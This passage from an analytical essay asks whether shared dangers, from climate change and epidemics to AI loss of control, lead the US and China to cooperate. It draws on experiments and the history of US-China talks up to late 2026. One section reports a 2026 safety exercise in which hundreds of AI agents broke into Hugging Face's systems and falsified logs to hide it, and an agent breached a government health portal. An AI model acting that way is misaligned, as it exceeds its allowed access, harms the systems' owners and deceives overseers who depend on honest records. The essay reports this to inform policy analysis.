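The other six groups in the 145–155 game still had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping the loss, while no group in the 140–160 game had any chance. The students also broke their public pledges more often as the uncertainty grew (last column).

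A warning can restore some of the cooperation lost when people don't know how much is needed to prevent a catastrophe. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, ran a ten-round game with 240 people in groups of six. Nine of the ten groups that knew the target was $120 raised that much. Only three of ten did so when the target could be anything from $0 to $240. When other groups learned halfway through that it lay between $108 and $132, seven of ten raised $120. After a vaguer warning, of $84 to $156, only four of ten did. With so few groups, the difference between seven and three could be due to chance. Even after the precise warning, only two groups raised the $132 that would have guaranteed their safety.

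These results fit the climate record fairly well. Scientists agree that warming is dangerous but cannot say exactly how much warming would make an ice sheet collapse. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* points out that emissions cuts by China and the United States could be a coordination game (a category that includes assurance games) if both knew the threshold and needed each other to stay below it. In such a case, Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, "nature herself enforces an agreement". Without a known threshold, each government can tell itself that its next tonne of CO2 will make no difference. In 2014, both presidents chose targets close to what they already planned.

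Smith, who ran the American response to Ebola, argues that viruses are easier to defeat than terrorism or nuclear threats because scientists can count cases and project how many will follow. The graph she showed the Chinese ambassador in 2014 was a fairly precise warning of this kind. But in January 2020 the Chinese government saw the danger of COVID-19 even more clearly, and it hid what it knew.

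### From students to governments

Students playing for €40 differ from governments, mostly in ways that make cooperation look easier than it is for governments. The students are strangers with no history of quarrels. Each keeps the same money however well the others do, while a government may prefer a smaller gain that leaves its rival further behind. The students also saw what everyone had paid, but a government can conceal its emissions, disease cases or weapons.

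The players also decided for themselves, whereas presidents act for other people. Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016) tested this difference in *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*. They divided groups of 18 into six "countries" of three, each with a representative who paid on behalf of the other two. In the first game, a third of these groups reached the target, compared with 60 per cent of ordinary groups of six. The voters then tended to re-elect the representatives who had paid least. By the third game, fairer representatives were often paying extra to make up for the selfish ones, and the groups did about as well as the ordinary ones. This may be encouraging for climate summits with nearly 200 governments, but it helps less when there are only two, because each can refuse to make up for the other.

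Governments also face many dangers at once. *Cooperative climate action under background risk* suggests that experiments that test one risk alone may mislead, because in reality people decide whether to cooperate while also facing wars, pandemics and political division.

In *Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms*, Vriens, Szekely and colleagues (2024) report a month-long version of the game run in Spain in 2018 with 286 people, who paid more when the risk within the game rose from 60 to 90 per cent. The researchers repeated the experiment with 293 new people in June 2020, when masks were compulsory in Spain. They expected the pandemic to make people more cooperative, but the new group paid about as much as the first and reached the target about as often. The strong claim about rivals roughly requires that living through one danger make people more generous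 in general. In these experiments, people gave more when paying would remove the danger in the game, but living through the pandemic did not make them more generous overall.

The experiments are most useful for checking the logic. People with no reason to dislike one another failed half the time to prevent a likely and avoidable loss, so rival governments are unlikely to find it easier.

### The cases side by side

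The table compares five episodes between the two governments. The costs and gains are judgements, since neither government has published its own estimates.

| | Climate, 2014–2016 | Climate, 2021–2024 | Ebola, 2014–2015 | COVID-19, 2020 | Ebola, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom they blamed | Each other, less than before | Each other, moderately | Neither country | Each other, bitterly | Neither country |
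| Speed of harm | Decades | Decades | Weeks | Weeks | Weeks |
| Strategic cost of cooperating | Low | Low for talks, high for clean technology | Very low | High for vaccines and scarce supplies | Very low |
| Gain at home | Cleaner air in China, a success for both presidents | Greater for Biden than for Xi | Protection and credit | Less than from blaming the other | Small |
| Existing institutions | Five years of regular talks | Rebuilt around two envoys | A decade of joint health work | Mostly cut since 2017 | Few left |
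| Highest grade reached | Coordinated action | Coordinated action | Coordinated action | Coordinated action, briefly | None found |
| Insulation | Survived other disputes | Suspended over Taiwan, then resumed | Survived other disputes | Broke down with the wider relationship | Untested |

Neither government made a strategic concession in any of the five cases. They cooperated where they had little to lose, so the cases provide very little evidence about whether fear can make a rival give up something valuable.

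In the model's terms, A and L were close to zero in West Africa. The United States and China had so little to gain by holding out that even a modest fear was enough for them to cooperate. The exception was the drug ZMapp, where patents were at stake.

Vaccines against COVID-19 were closer to a race, because the first country to have one stood to gain a good deal (a large A). Each government expected its own scientists to succeed, so it believed that refusing to pool research added little to the danger (a small difference between p₁ and p₀). These are the conditions for a prisoner's dilemma. The virus was already everywhere by then, so neither government could avoid the catastrophe by holding back.

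The model does not include blame, but blame changes the payoffs. A leader who has told voters or party members that a rival caused the disaster will look weak if he then asks that rival for help. Neither president had such an accusation to make during the Ebola outbreak. In 2020 the two governments blamed each other for the pandemic, and each gained more at home from the accusation than it could expect from cooperation.

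The speed of the harm seems to explain little. The two governments cooperated on climate change, which will do its damage over decades, and on Ebola, when cases were doubling every three weeks, but failed to cooperate on COVID-19, which also spread fast. Slow harm may even have helped the climate talks, because negotiators had nine months to agree on a text and both presidents could make commitments that would fall due after they expected to leave office.

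Ebola in 2026 does not fit the pattern easily. The United States and China did not cooperate, although doing so would have required little of either and neither blamed the other. Being easy therefore cannot be enough for cooperation to happen when the officials who could arrange it are missing.

### Leaders, relations and fear

American presidents' attitudes to cooperation explain only part of the pattern, although many Americans would say simply that Obama wanted to cooperate and Trump didn't. Both American withdrawals from climate cooperation followed Trump's election victories, and his White House pressed for the cuts in Beijing. But Xi Jinping governed China during all five episodes, so a change of leader cannot explain why China's behavior varied. China suspended the climate talks in 2022, when Biden was president and wanted them more than Xi did. Chinese officials also turned away American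 disease experts in January 2020, when Trump was still praising Xi.

The general state of relations better matches when the two governments cooperated. Feigenbaum (2020), in *U.S.-China Coordination Missing in Action on Coronavirus*, describes several earlier crises in which they helped each other. In 2008, for example, after a food safety scandal in China, the US Food and Drug Administration opened offices there and worked with Chinese officials to certify inspectors. These cases all came before the trade war, and he found no similar cooperation in the spring of 2020.

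Still, cooperation has only loosely tracked the state of relations. The Copenhagen climate talks went badly in 2009, a month after Obama's friendly visit to Beijing. Kerry and Xie issued their Shanghai climate statement in 2021, a month after the public row in Alaska. In 2026 the presidents were holding summits, but their governments fought Ebola separately. The explanation is also partly circular, because people judge relations in part by how much the two governments cooperate.

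US–China relations probably affect cooperation most through the officials who carry it out, since a post emptied by a quarrel can stay empty long after the quarrel ends. Smith's main advice to later governments is to handle disease separately from the wider relationship. The White House did this in 2014, but both governments have to do it, and in 2021 Wang Yi told Kerry plainly that China would not separate climate from the wider relationship.

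The last factor, the severity of the threat, explains the outcomes worst, although the strong claim says it should matter most. COVID-19 killed far more Americans and Chinese than any other threat in the table had by then, yet it produced the most bitter failure. A defender of the strong claim could reply that the virus frightened the two governments at different times. The model gives this reply some support, since fear on one side is not enough for cooperation. But it is hard to think of a threat that would frighten both governments enough at once if a pandemic that killed millions of people within a year did not.

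Five episodes are too few to separate the possible causes. Feigenbaum lists seven reasons for the failure of 2020, from the two leaders' personalities to Chinese censorship, and a single case cannot show which were essential. The five episodes are also not independent. The same two presidents announced the climate targets and the Ebola cooperation on the same day, and the breakdown over COVID-19 helped to empty the offices where nobody was left to call in 2026. Knowing that cooperation happened also makes it easier to conclude that it required little strategic sacrifice.

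A few cases can disprove a general rule. COVID-19 shows that a severe shared threat does not always bring the United States and China together, and Ebola in 2026 shows that they do not always cooperate even when doing so would demand little of them. Neither case can prove that low demands or old friendships are necessary for cooperation, so it helps to look at other rivals.

### Smallpox and the Cold War

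The Soviet Union returned to the WHO in the late 1950s after staying away for most of a decade. In 1958 its deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed at the WHO's annual assembly in Minneapolis that the world eradicate smallpox. He quoted a letter from Thomas Jefferson to Edward Jenner, the inventor of the vaccine, predicting that future nations would know of the disease only from history. The other members agreed to the goal a year later but provided little money. The United States preferred a campaign against malaria, and President Lyndon Johnson did not support the smallpox plan until 1965.

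From 1967 the WHO ran a much larger smallpox programme under an American, Donald Henderson. Henderson later said the WHO's director-general had expected the programme to fail and wanted an American in charge to take the blame. The Soviet Union gave about 1.4 billion doses of vaccine over two decades. The United States paid for and staffed a campaign in about 20 countries in West and Central Africa, and an American company designed a forked needle that let the same amount of vaccine protect many more people. The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in October 1977.

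The smallpox eradication campaign was coordinated action on a greater scale than anything the United States and China have attempted. It was also very well insulated from the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union. Between Zhdanov's speech and the WHO's declaration of success in May 1980, the two superpowers came close to nuclear war over Cuba, armed opposite sides in Vietnam and put their forces on alert during the 1973 war in the Middle East. Their relations were worse than US–China relations in 2020, so bad relations alone don't make cooperation impossible.

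The other conditions were unusually favourable. Nobody blamed either country for smallpox. The target of zero cases was as clear as in the easiest of the laboratory games, and health workers could check whether it had been met. The WHO acted as an intermediary, so Soviet vaccine and American money could support the same programme without a treaty between Moscow and Washington. Eradication was also cheap. The whole programme cost about $300 million from 1967 to 1979, while the United States alone had been spending about $150 million a year to keep the disease out.

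Fear of a catastrophe at home played little part in US–Soviet cooperation against smallpox. Like Ebola in 2014, the disease was mostly a danger to other countries. The last US cases were in 1949, and the Soviet Union had ended transmission at home in the 1930s, although a traveller brought the disease to Moscow at the end of 1959.

It is also a case people remember because it succeeded. The malaria campaign of the same years failed, though insecticide-resistant mosquitoes did more to defeat it than the Cold War did.

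The Cold War rivalry extended even to smallpox. While Soviet factories made vaccine for the world, a secret Soviet programme developed the virus as a weapon. Ken Alibek, one of the programme's senior managers, moved to the United States in 1992 and said that the Soviet military had kept tonnes of the virus. Eradication made such a weapon more dangerous because countries stopped vaccinating their people. The United States and Russia still hold the only officially acknowledged stocks, in Atlanta and in Koltsovo, Siberia, and the WHO's members have repeatedly put off deciding when to destroy them.

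## AI loss of control as a common danger, 2023–2026

The United States and the Soviet Union could fight smallpox together without either giving up much. Cooperating on AI is harder because both Washington and Beijing expect large military and commercial gains from the systems that people might fail to control. Some researchers still think fear of AI could lead the two countries to cooperate where fear of a pandemic did not, since nobody would win a race that ended in loss of control.

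### A prize the winner could not keep

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California made the starkest version of this argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Engineers build a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until it does well at its training tasks, and nobody can read its aims from those numbers. It may therefore learn aims that happened to produce good results in training. People can correct such a system while it is weak, but it could stop them if it became far better than people at science, persuasion and hacking. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that it would then use up what people need to live, whether Americans or Chinese had built it.

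With climate change and pandemics, a country that competes instead of cooperating can still gain something. A country that burns coal keeps the factories it built with the energy, and the first country with a vaccine can protect its own people first. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the winner of an AI race would gain nothing. They compare AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung pays several times more than the one before, but the top rung sets off an explosion that kills everyone, and nobody knows how many rungs there are.

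Senior Western and Chinese scientists have taken a less absolute view at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that began in October 2023. Participants have included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and Andrew Yao, China's most honoured computer scientist. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed limits on AI systems, including a ban on systems copying or improving themselves without human approval. They also recalled how scientists and governments had cooperated to avoid nuclear war. In Venice that September, they warned that loss of human control over AI could be catastrophic for humanity. Scientists from the two countries can evidently agree on a text, but they signed as individuals, and neither government has adopted their limits.

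### Reasons to race anyway

The winner loses everything only if the catastrophe happens, and experts disagree widely about how likely that is. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, the median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5 per cent. Between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the wording of the question, put it at 10 per cent or more. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI would spread over decades, as electricity did, and that people could control it by fairly ordinary means.

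A government that puts the chance of losing control of AI at 5 per cent, a risk nobody would take on an airliner, may still prefer to race if it thinks slowing down would almost certainly give its rival a military lead. By the same estimate, the winner would keep its gains 19 times out of 20.

Another difficulty is that the same research can make AI both safer and more powerful. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of whom worked on safety, published a way to train systems on people's judgements of which of two results was better, so that the systems would do what people meant. Five years later the same method helped to turn a program that predicted text into ChatGPT. If an American laboratory taught a Chinese one how to make its systems follow instructions reliably, the Chinese systems would be safer but also more useful to a Chinese company or army. Sharing methods for testing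 a system would reveal less, though the test results would still show what the system can do.

Restraint is also hard to verify. Analysts can spot a large data centre in satellite images and estimate how much electricity it uses, but they cannot tell from this whether its chips are being used to train a forbidden system or to answer customers' questions. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the system they were training. Inspectors would collect some of the chips, and the developer would have to show that the training it reported reproduced the snapshots. Inspectors would also need to know who owned the world's large stocks of advanced chips. Neither the United States nor China has agreed to a scheme like this.

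AI has few of the features that made cooperation easy in the earlier cases. Holding back would put either country at a serious strategic disadvantage. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by the American broadcaster VOA, thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Roussel and colleagues found that a race is hardest to avoid when the two sides are nearly level. Nobody knows where the danger begins, and in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments that kind of uncertainty destroyed cooperation. American and Chinese health agencies had worked together for a decade before Ebola, but officials from the two countries have no comparable history on AI.

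The one condition that still favours cooperation is that neither president can blame the other for an AI disaster, because no AI accident has yet killed large numbers of people in either country. Judging by COVID-19, this advantage could disappear within weeks of the first serious accident.

### From Bletchley to Lima, 2023–2024

Britain invited China to the first global summit on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, despite objections from some British politicians. China and the United States joined 26 other countries and the European Union in declaring that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberately or by accident. The declaration mentioned problems of control but did not require its signatories to act. Two weeks before the summit, the United States had tightened its restrictions on selling AI chips to China.

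Later that month Biden and Xi met in California and agreed that their governments should talk about AI. The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese delegation complained about American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office. They cooperated more at the United Nations, where each supported a general resolution on AI that the other had proposed.

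The most specific result came in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment, which China had not made publicly before. Four months earlier, Beijing had suspended nuclear arms control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan, so the two governments managed this small piece of cooperation despite a dispute on a closely related subject.

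But the pledge, a useful parallel step by the two countries, required little of either. The United States had already adopted the same policy in 2022, and nothing suggests that Xi wanted to let a computer launch China's missiles. The two leaders did not say how either country could verify the other's compliance.

The two governments' approaches to AI then diverged. China signed a declaration on AI at a summit in Paris in February 2025, but the United States refused to. Vice-President JD Vance told the meeting that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. That July, the Trump administration published a plan for winning the AI race, and China proposed a new world organisation for cooperation on AI.

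### The agents of summer 2026

People who feared losing control of AI got a concrete example in the summer of 2026. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents, AI systems that carry out long computer tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models for download. The agents ran on OpenAI's models and falsified logs to try to hide what they had done. VOA, which cites Reuters for these details, also reports that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

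The attack met only half of the usual definition of loss of control. The agents acted outside human direction, but nothing suggests that people were unable to stop them. Even so, hundreds of agents had broken into another company's systems and tried to hide the evidence. This was much closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares fear than anything governments had seen when they met at Bletchley.

Agents that falsify logs could also make an attack hard to trace. If they attacked a Chinese hospital, Washington might not know at first whose agents they were, and Beijing might reasonably suspect the US government.

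### A dialogue and a telephone line

On 20 September 2026, a few days before Xi arrived in Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two governments alert each other to AI incidents. The two sides left chip controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). The Taiwanese news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led the talks. Both men were also negotiating over tariffs, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the AI discussions as part of the two countries' trade consultations.

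Trump did not sound eager for new AI rules. Before the summit he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi said at the White House that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control.

Late on 25 September the White House announced a channel for reporting incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which used Trump's preferred name for AI. China's foreign ministry confirmed both arrangements the following day. The next meeting was to take place by November.

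The attack on Hugging Face probably helped produce this agreement, though the evidence is mostly the timing. Bessent said future talks might cover how to respond to autonomous agents that nobody could control, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. But Trump and Xi were already meeting regularly in 2026, and both wanted results to announce.

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would have to tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told VOA that a likely trigger for reporting would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm,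 such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks. Governments would find accidents easier to discuss, but in the first hours they may not know whether an incident was accidental or deliberate.

Triolo also pointed out that each government would first have to make its own companies report incidents. The history of COVID-19 supports him. In January 2020 the head of the Chinese CDC spoke to his American counterpart but had little to pass on, because officials in Wuhan were withholding bad news from Beijing. A Chinese AI company might likewise withhold news of an incident for fear of punishment, and an American one might do so to protect its share price.

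A telephone line also works only if the other side answers. During the balloon dispute of February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his US counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, therefore want the two governments to get into the habit of talking before an emergency. The Ebola response relied on such habits.

### New chip controls, 16 November

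On 10 November Bessent spoke at a dinner of the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report. He said they would also keep competing and neither should have any illusions about that. The Chinese outlet ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026) reports that he also said the two countries should put their common goals above their competing interests, which is close to the strong claim about shared threats.

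Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted China's access to computing power again. Earlier rules had limited the sale of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. The new rule requires certain data centres abroad to get a licence before supplying large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), guidance issued on 1 December gave some operators that already had such customers until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission.

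The rule could slow some of China's best laboratories considerably. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites unnamed people familiar with the companies. One said that Moonshot, a Beijing developer that rents much of its computing power abroad, expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all foreign access. Its next flagship model might not appear until mid-2027. Zhipu, also in Beijing, had hoped to finish its next large model by the end of 2026 and might now need until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

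American companies were already making these laboratories' work harder. In September Anthropic said it had detected nearly 200 million exchanges with its models that it linked to distillation, in which a developer trains its own system on a better system's answers. It attributed them to Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu and other Chinese developers. Moonshot has said its latest model improved because of the company's own design changes.

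If distillation matters as much as Anthropic suggests, the United States would lose less of its lead by slowing down than people expect, because Chinese laboratories that learn partly from American models would probably slow down too. This weakens one argument against American restraint, but neither government seems to have made the point.

Bessent argued that American laboratories must stay ahead to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Having fewer laboratories at the frontier might reduce the chances of an accident, but the new rule does not slow the American ones, whose agents caused the summer's incidents.

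It may also make a later agreement harder to verify. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to train models on Chinese chips, and Triolo told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether those chips can sustain long training runs. The most advanced AI chips now come mostly from one American company, Nvidia, so the United States has some idea where they are. It would know much less about chips China made itself.

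### The Shenzhen meeting, 19 November

Trump and Xi met despite the chip rule, to which China's foreign and commerce ministries had both objected. They talked for about an hour on the sidelines of a summit of Pacific leaders. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi still called for closer coordination against the risks of AI. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) describes a warm mood. Xi had met Trump at the airport, which he had never done for any other foreign leader.

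On the day of his meeting with Xi, Trump told NBC that they both thought some minimal limits on AI would be good. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he replied that they had not discussed definitions (張, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*). He also told Fox News that they would work together on sensible rules (UDN, *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*). On 20 November he announced at the White House that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ reported that he did not say what these would be or when anyone would negotiate them (*Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

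Bessent made the most specific claim, telling CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions". This goes much further than the 2024 nuclear pledge, because armies already use AI to analyse drone images and identify possible targets. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. The Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, published by Centrum.cz, compared Bessent's words with the Chinese foreign ministry's summary, which mentions human control of AI in general but no limits on military systems.

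| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to call AI | Xi likes "super intelligence" | China respects the American wording | Mint |
| Incident channel | The two sides will set one up | The same | Mint |
| Rules for AI | "Joint guardrails" | More communication and coordination on safety risks | KJZZ, Global Times |
| AI in military decisions | Humans must always be involved | No mention | Centrum.cz |

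Bessent may have reported the conversation accurately, since leaders often say things in private that their officials leave out of a summary. But only one side has reported the military understanding, whereas both governments published the nuclear pledge. Even if Xi agreed, the phrase is vague. It might require a commander to approve every strike, or only to approve an operation in which machines then chose hundreds of targets. TechRadar notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

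### The session reported for 27 November

The dialogue announced in September was supposed to meet by November. UDN reported shortly beforehand that the two governments had confirmed a session for 27 November and were preparing for it through their trade talks. On 24 November, a caption in Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese outlet Caixin, still listed the next dialogue only as due in November.

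There is no public confirmation that the session took place, and reports in early December described the mechanism's status as unclear. Officials may have met quietly, or the two governments may have treated the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange. In September, though, Chinese state media reported the AI talks within a day, and both governments have been keen to publicise their contacts this year. The silence is therefore some evidence that they postponed the session, but only weak evidence of why. The chip rule is an obvious possible reason. On 24 November Caixin also reported that Washington had put Megaspeed and other south-east Asian companies, one of them with links to Alibaba, on its export blacklist.

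Leaving chip controls out of the AI talks lets officials discuss accidents without first settling their largest dispute, much as negotiators saved the old science agreement by removing the most sensitive technologies. But the same officials lead the AI and trade talks through the same channels, and the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Beijing suspended climate talks over Taiwan in 2022, and it could as easily suspend these talks with the US Treasury over tariffs.

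### Who wants to slow down

In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and anything that might "stifle" the technology, which he called almost completely good, according to VOA. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) presented this as a clear contrast with Xi's position. Trump promised guardrails a day later, but this does not quite contradict his earlier remarks, because he could accept a bargain with Xi while refusing rules made by many governments. China wants the United Nations to have the central role.

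His government is also divided over how hard to press China. According to KJZZ, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favours selling it American chips, while Bessent, who runs the dialogue with Beijing, takes a harder line. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and a leading advocate of chip sales to China, resigned in November over his relationship with a woman alleged to be a Chinese spy, and returned within days. The American Conservative's *U.S. Hawks Seek to Escalate Across Multiple Fronts*, an opinion article sympathetic to better relations, says the Shenzhen declarations changed nothing and predicts that the hawks will gain ground in the new Congress.

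Other Americans want much tighter limits. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote in an essay published on 22 November that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a system a thousand times more capable than they were. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared the essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Voters in both parties had just shown in the midterm elections that they disliked new data centres. They complained mostly about noise and pollution, but a president who slowed the industry might now lose fewer votes than before.

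Chinese opinion is divided too. In October 2025, Andrew Yao and several other prominent Chinese scientists signed a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely. Other Chinese experts have rejected calls to slow down. When Elon Musk and others proposed a six-month pause in 2023, the security entrepreneur Zhou Hongyi argued that failing to develop the technology at all was the greatest danger. A pause would also leave the United States ahead. Any Chinese official who suspected that American talk of safety was meant to keep China behind would have found some support in the week of the Shenzhen summit.

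Most analysts who follow the talks expect little from them. McGuire told a panel that September's modest results might be close to the most the relationship would allow, though he thought talking could still build some confidence. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University suggested that the two sides begin by explaining how each sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University in Shanghai told Global Times that officials now had to carry out the understandings their leaders had reached. He Weiwen, a Chinese trade scholar, thought it was up to Washington to deal with the friction its chip rule had caused.

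Abiri proposes that the two governments discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system, because an alert is useful only after something has gone wrong. An agreement on such requirements would burden both sides more than a hotline, and it would be the first US–China agreement on AI to slow developers down. If American companies had to spend three months on tests and Chinese companies did not, China would gain three months, so each government would want to know that the other was enforcing the rule.

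### How far the two governments have gone

The nuclear pledge was parallel action. The incident channel and the exchange of testing methods would be coordinated action, since each side would give the other information it could use. So far the two governments have only promised these steps, and no one has reported an alert sent through the channel or an exchange of test methods. On the public record, cooperation on AI therefore remains below the level the two countries reached in the climate talks or in the Ebola laboratories of Sierra Leone.

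Neither government has made a strategic concession for the sake of AI safety. The closest either came was the American decision to let China buy Nvidia's H200 chips under licence. But the administration asked for no restraint in return, and Trump justified the decision by saying China would otherwise make its own chips. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200s.

Joint enforcement against third parties is even further away. Yudkowsky and Soares, who think nothing else would work, want a treaty under which nobody could run more than eight of the best 2024 chips without international monitoring, and the great powers would be ready to destroy an illegal data centre in a country that refused to comply. The closest either government has come is Bessent's remark in September that future talks might deal with terrorists or criminals who used AI to obtain cyber or biological weapons.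 Both states want to stop such groups, so this would be a fairly easy place to begin.

Policing other governments would be much harder. Washington would have to act against a friendly country such as the United Arab Emirates if that country trained a forbidden system, and Beijing might have to act against Russia. For now, the United States uses its influence over data centres in third countries mainly to keep computing power away from China.
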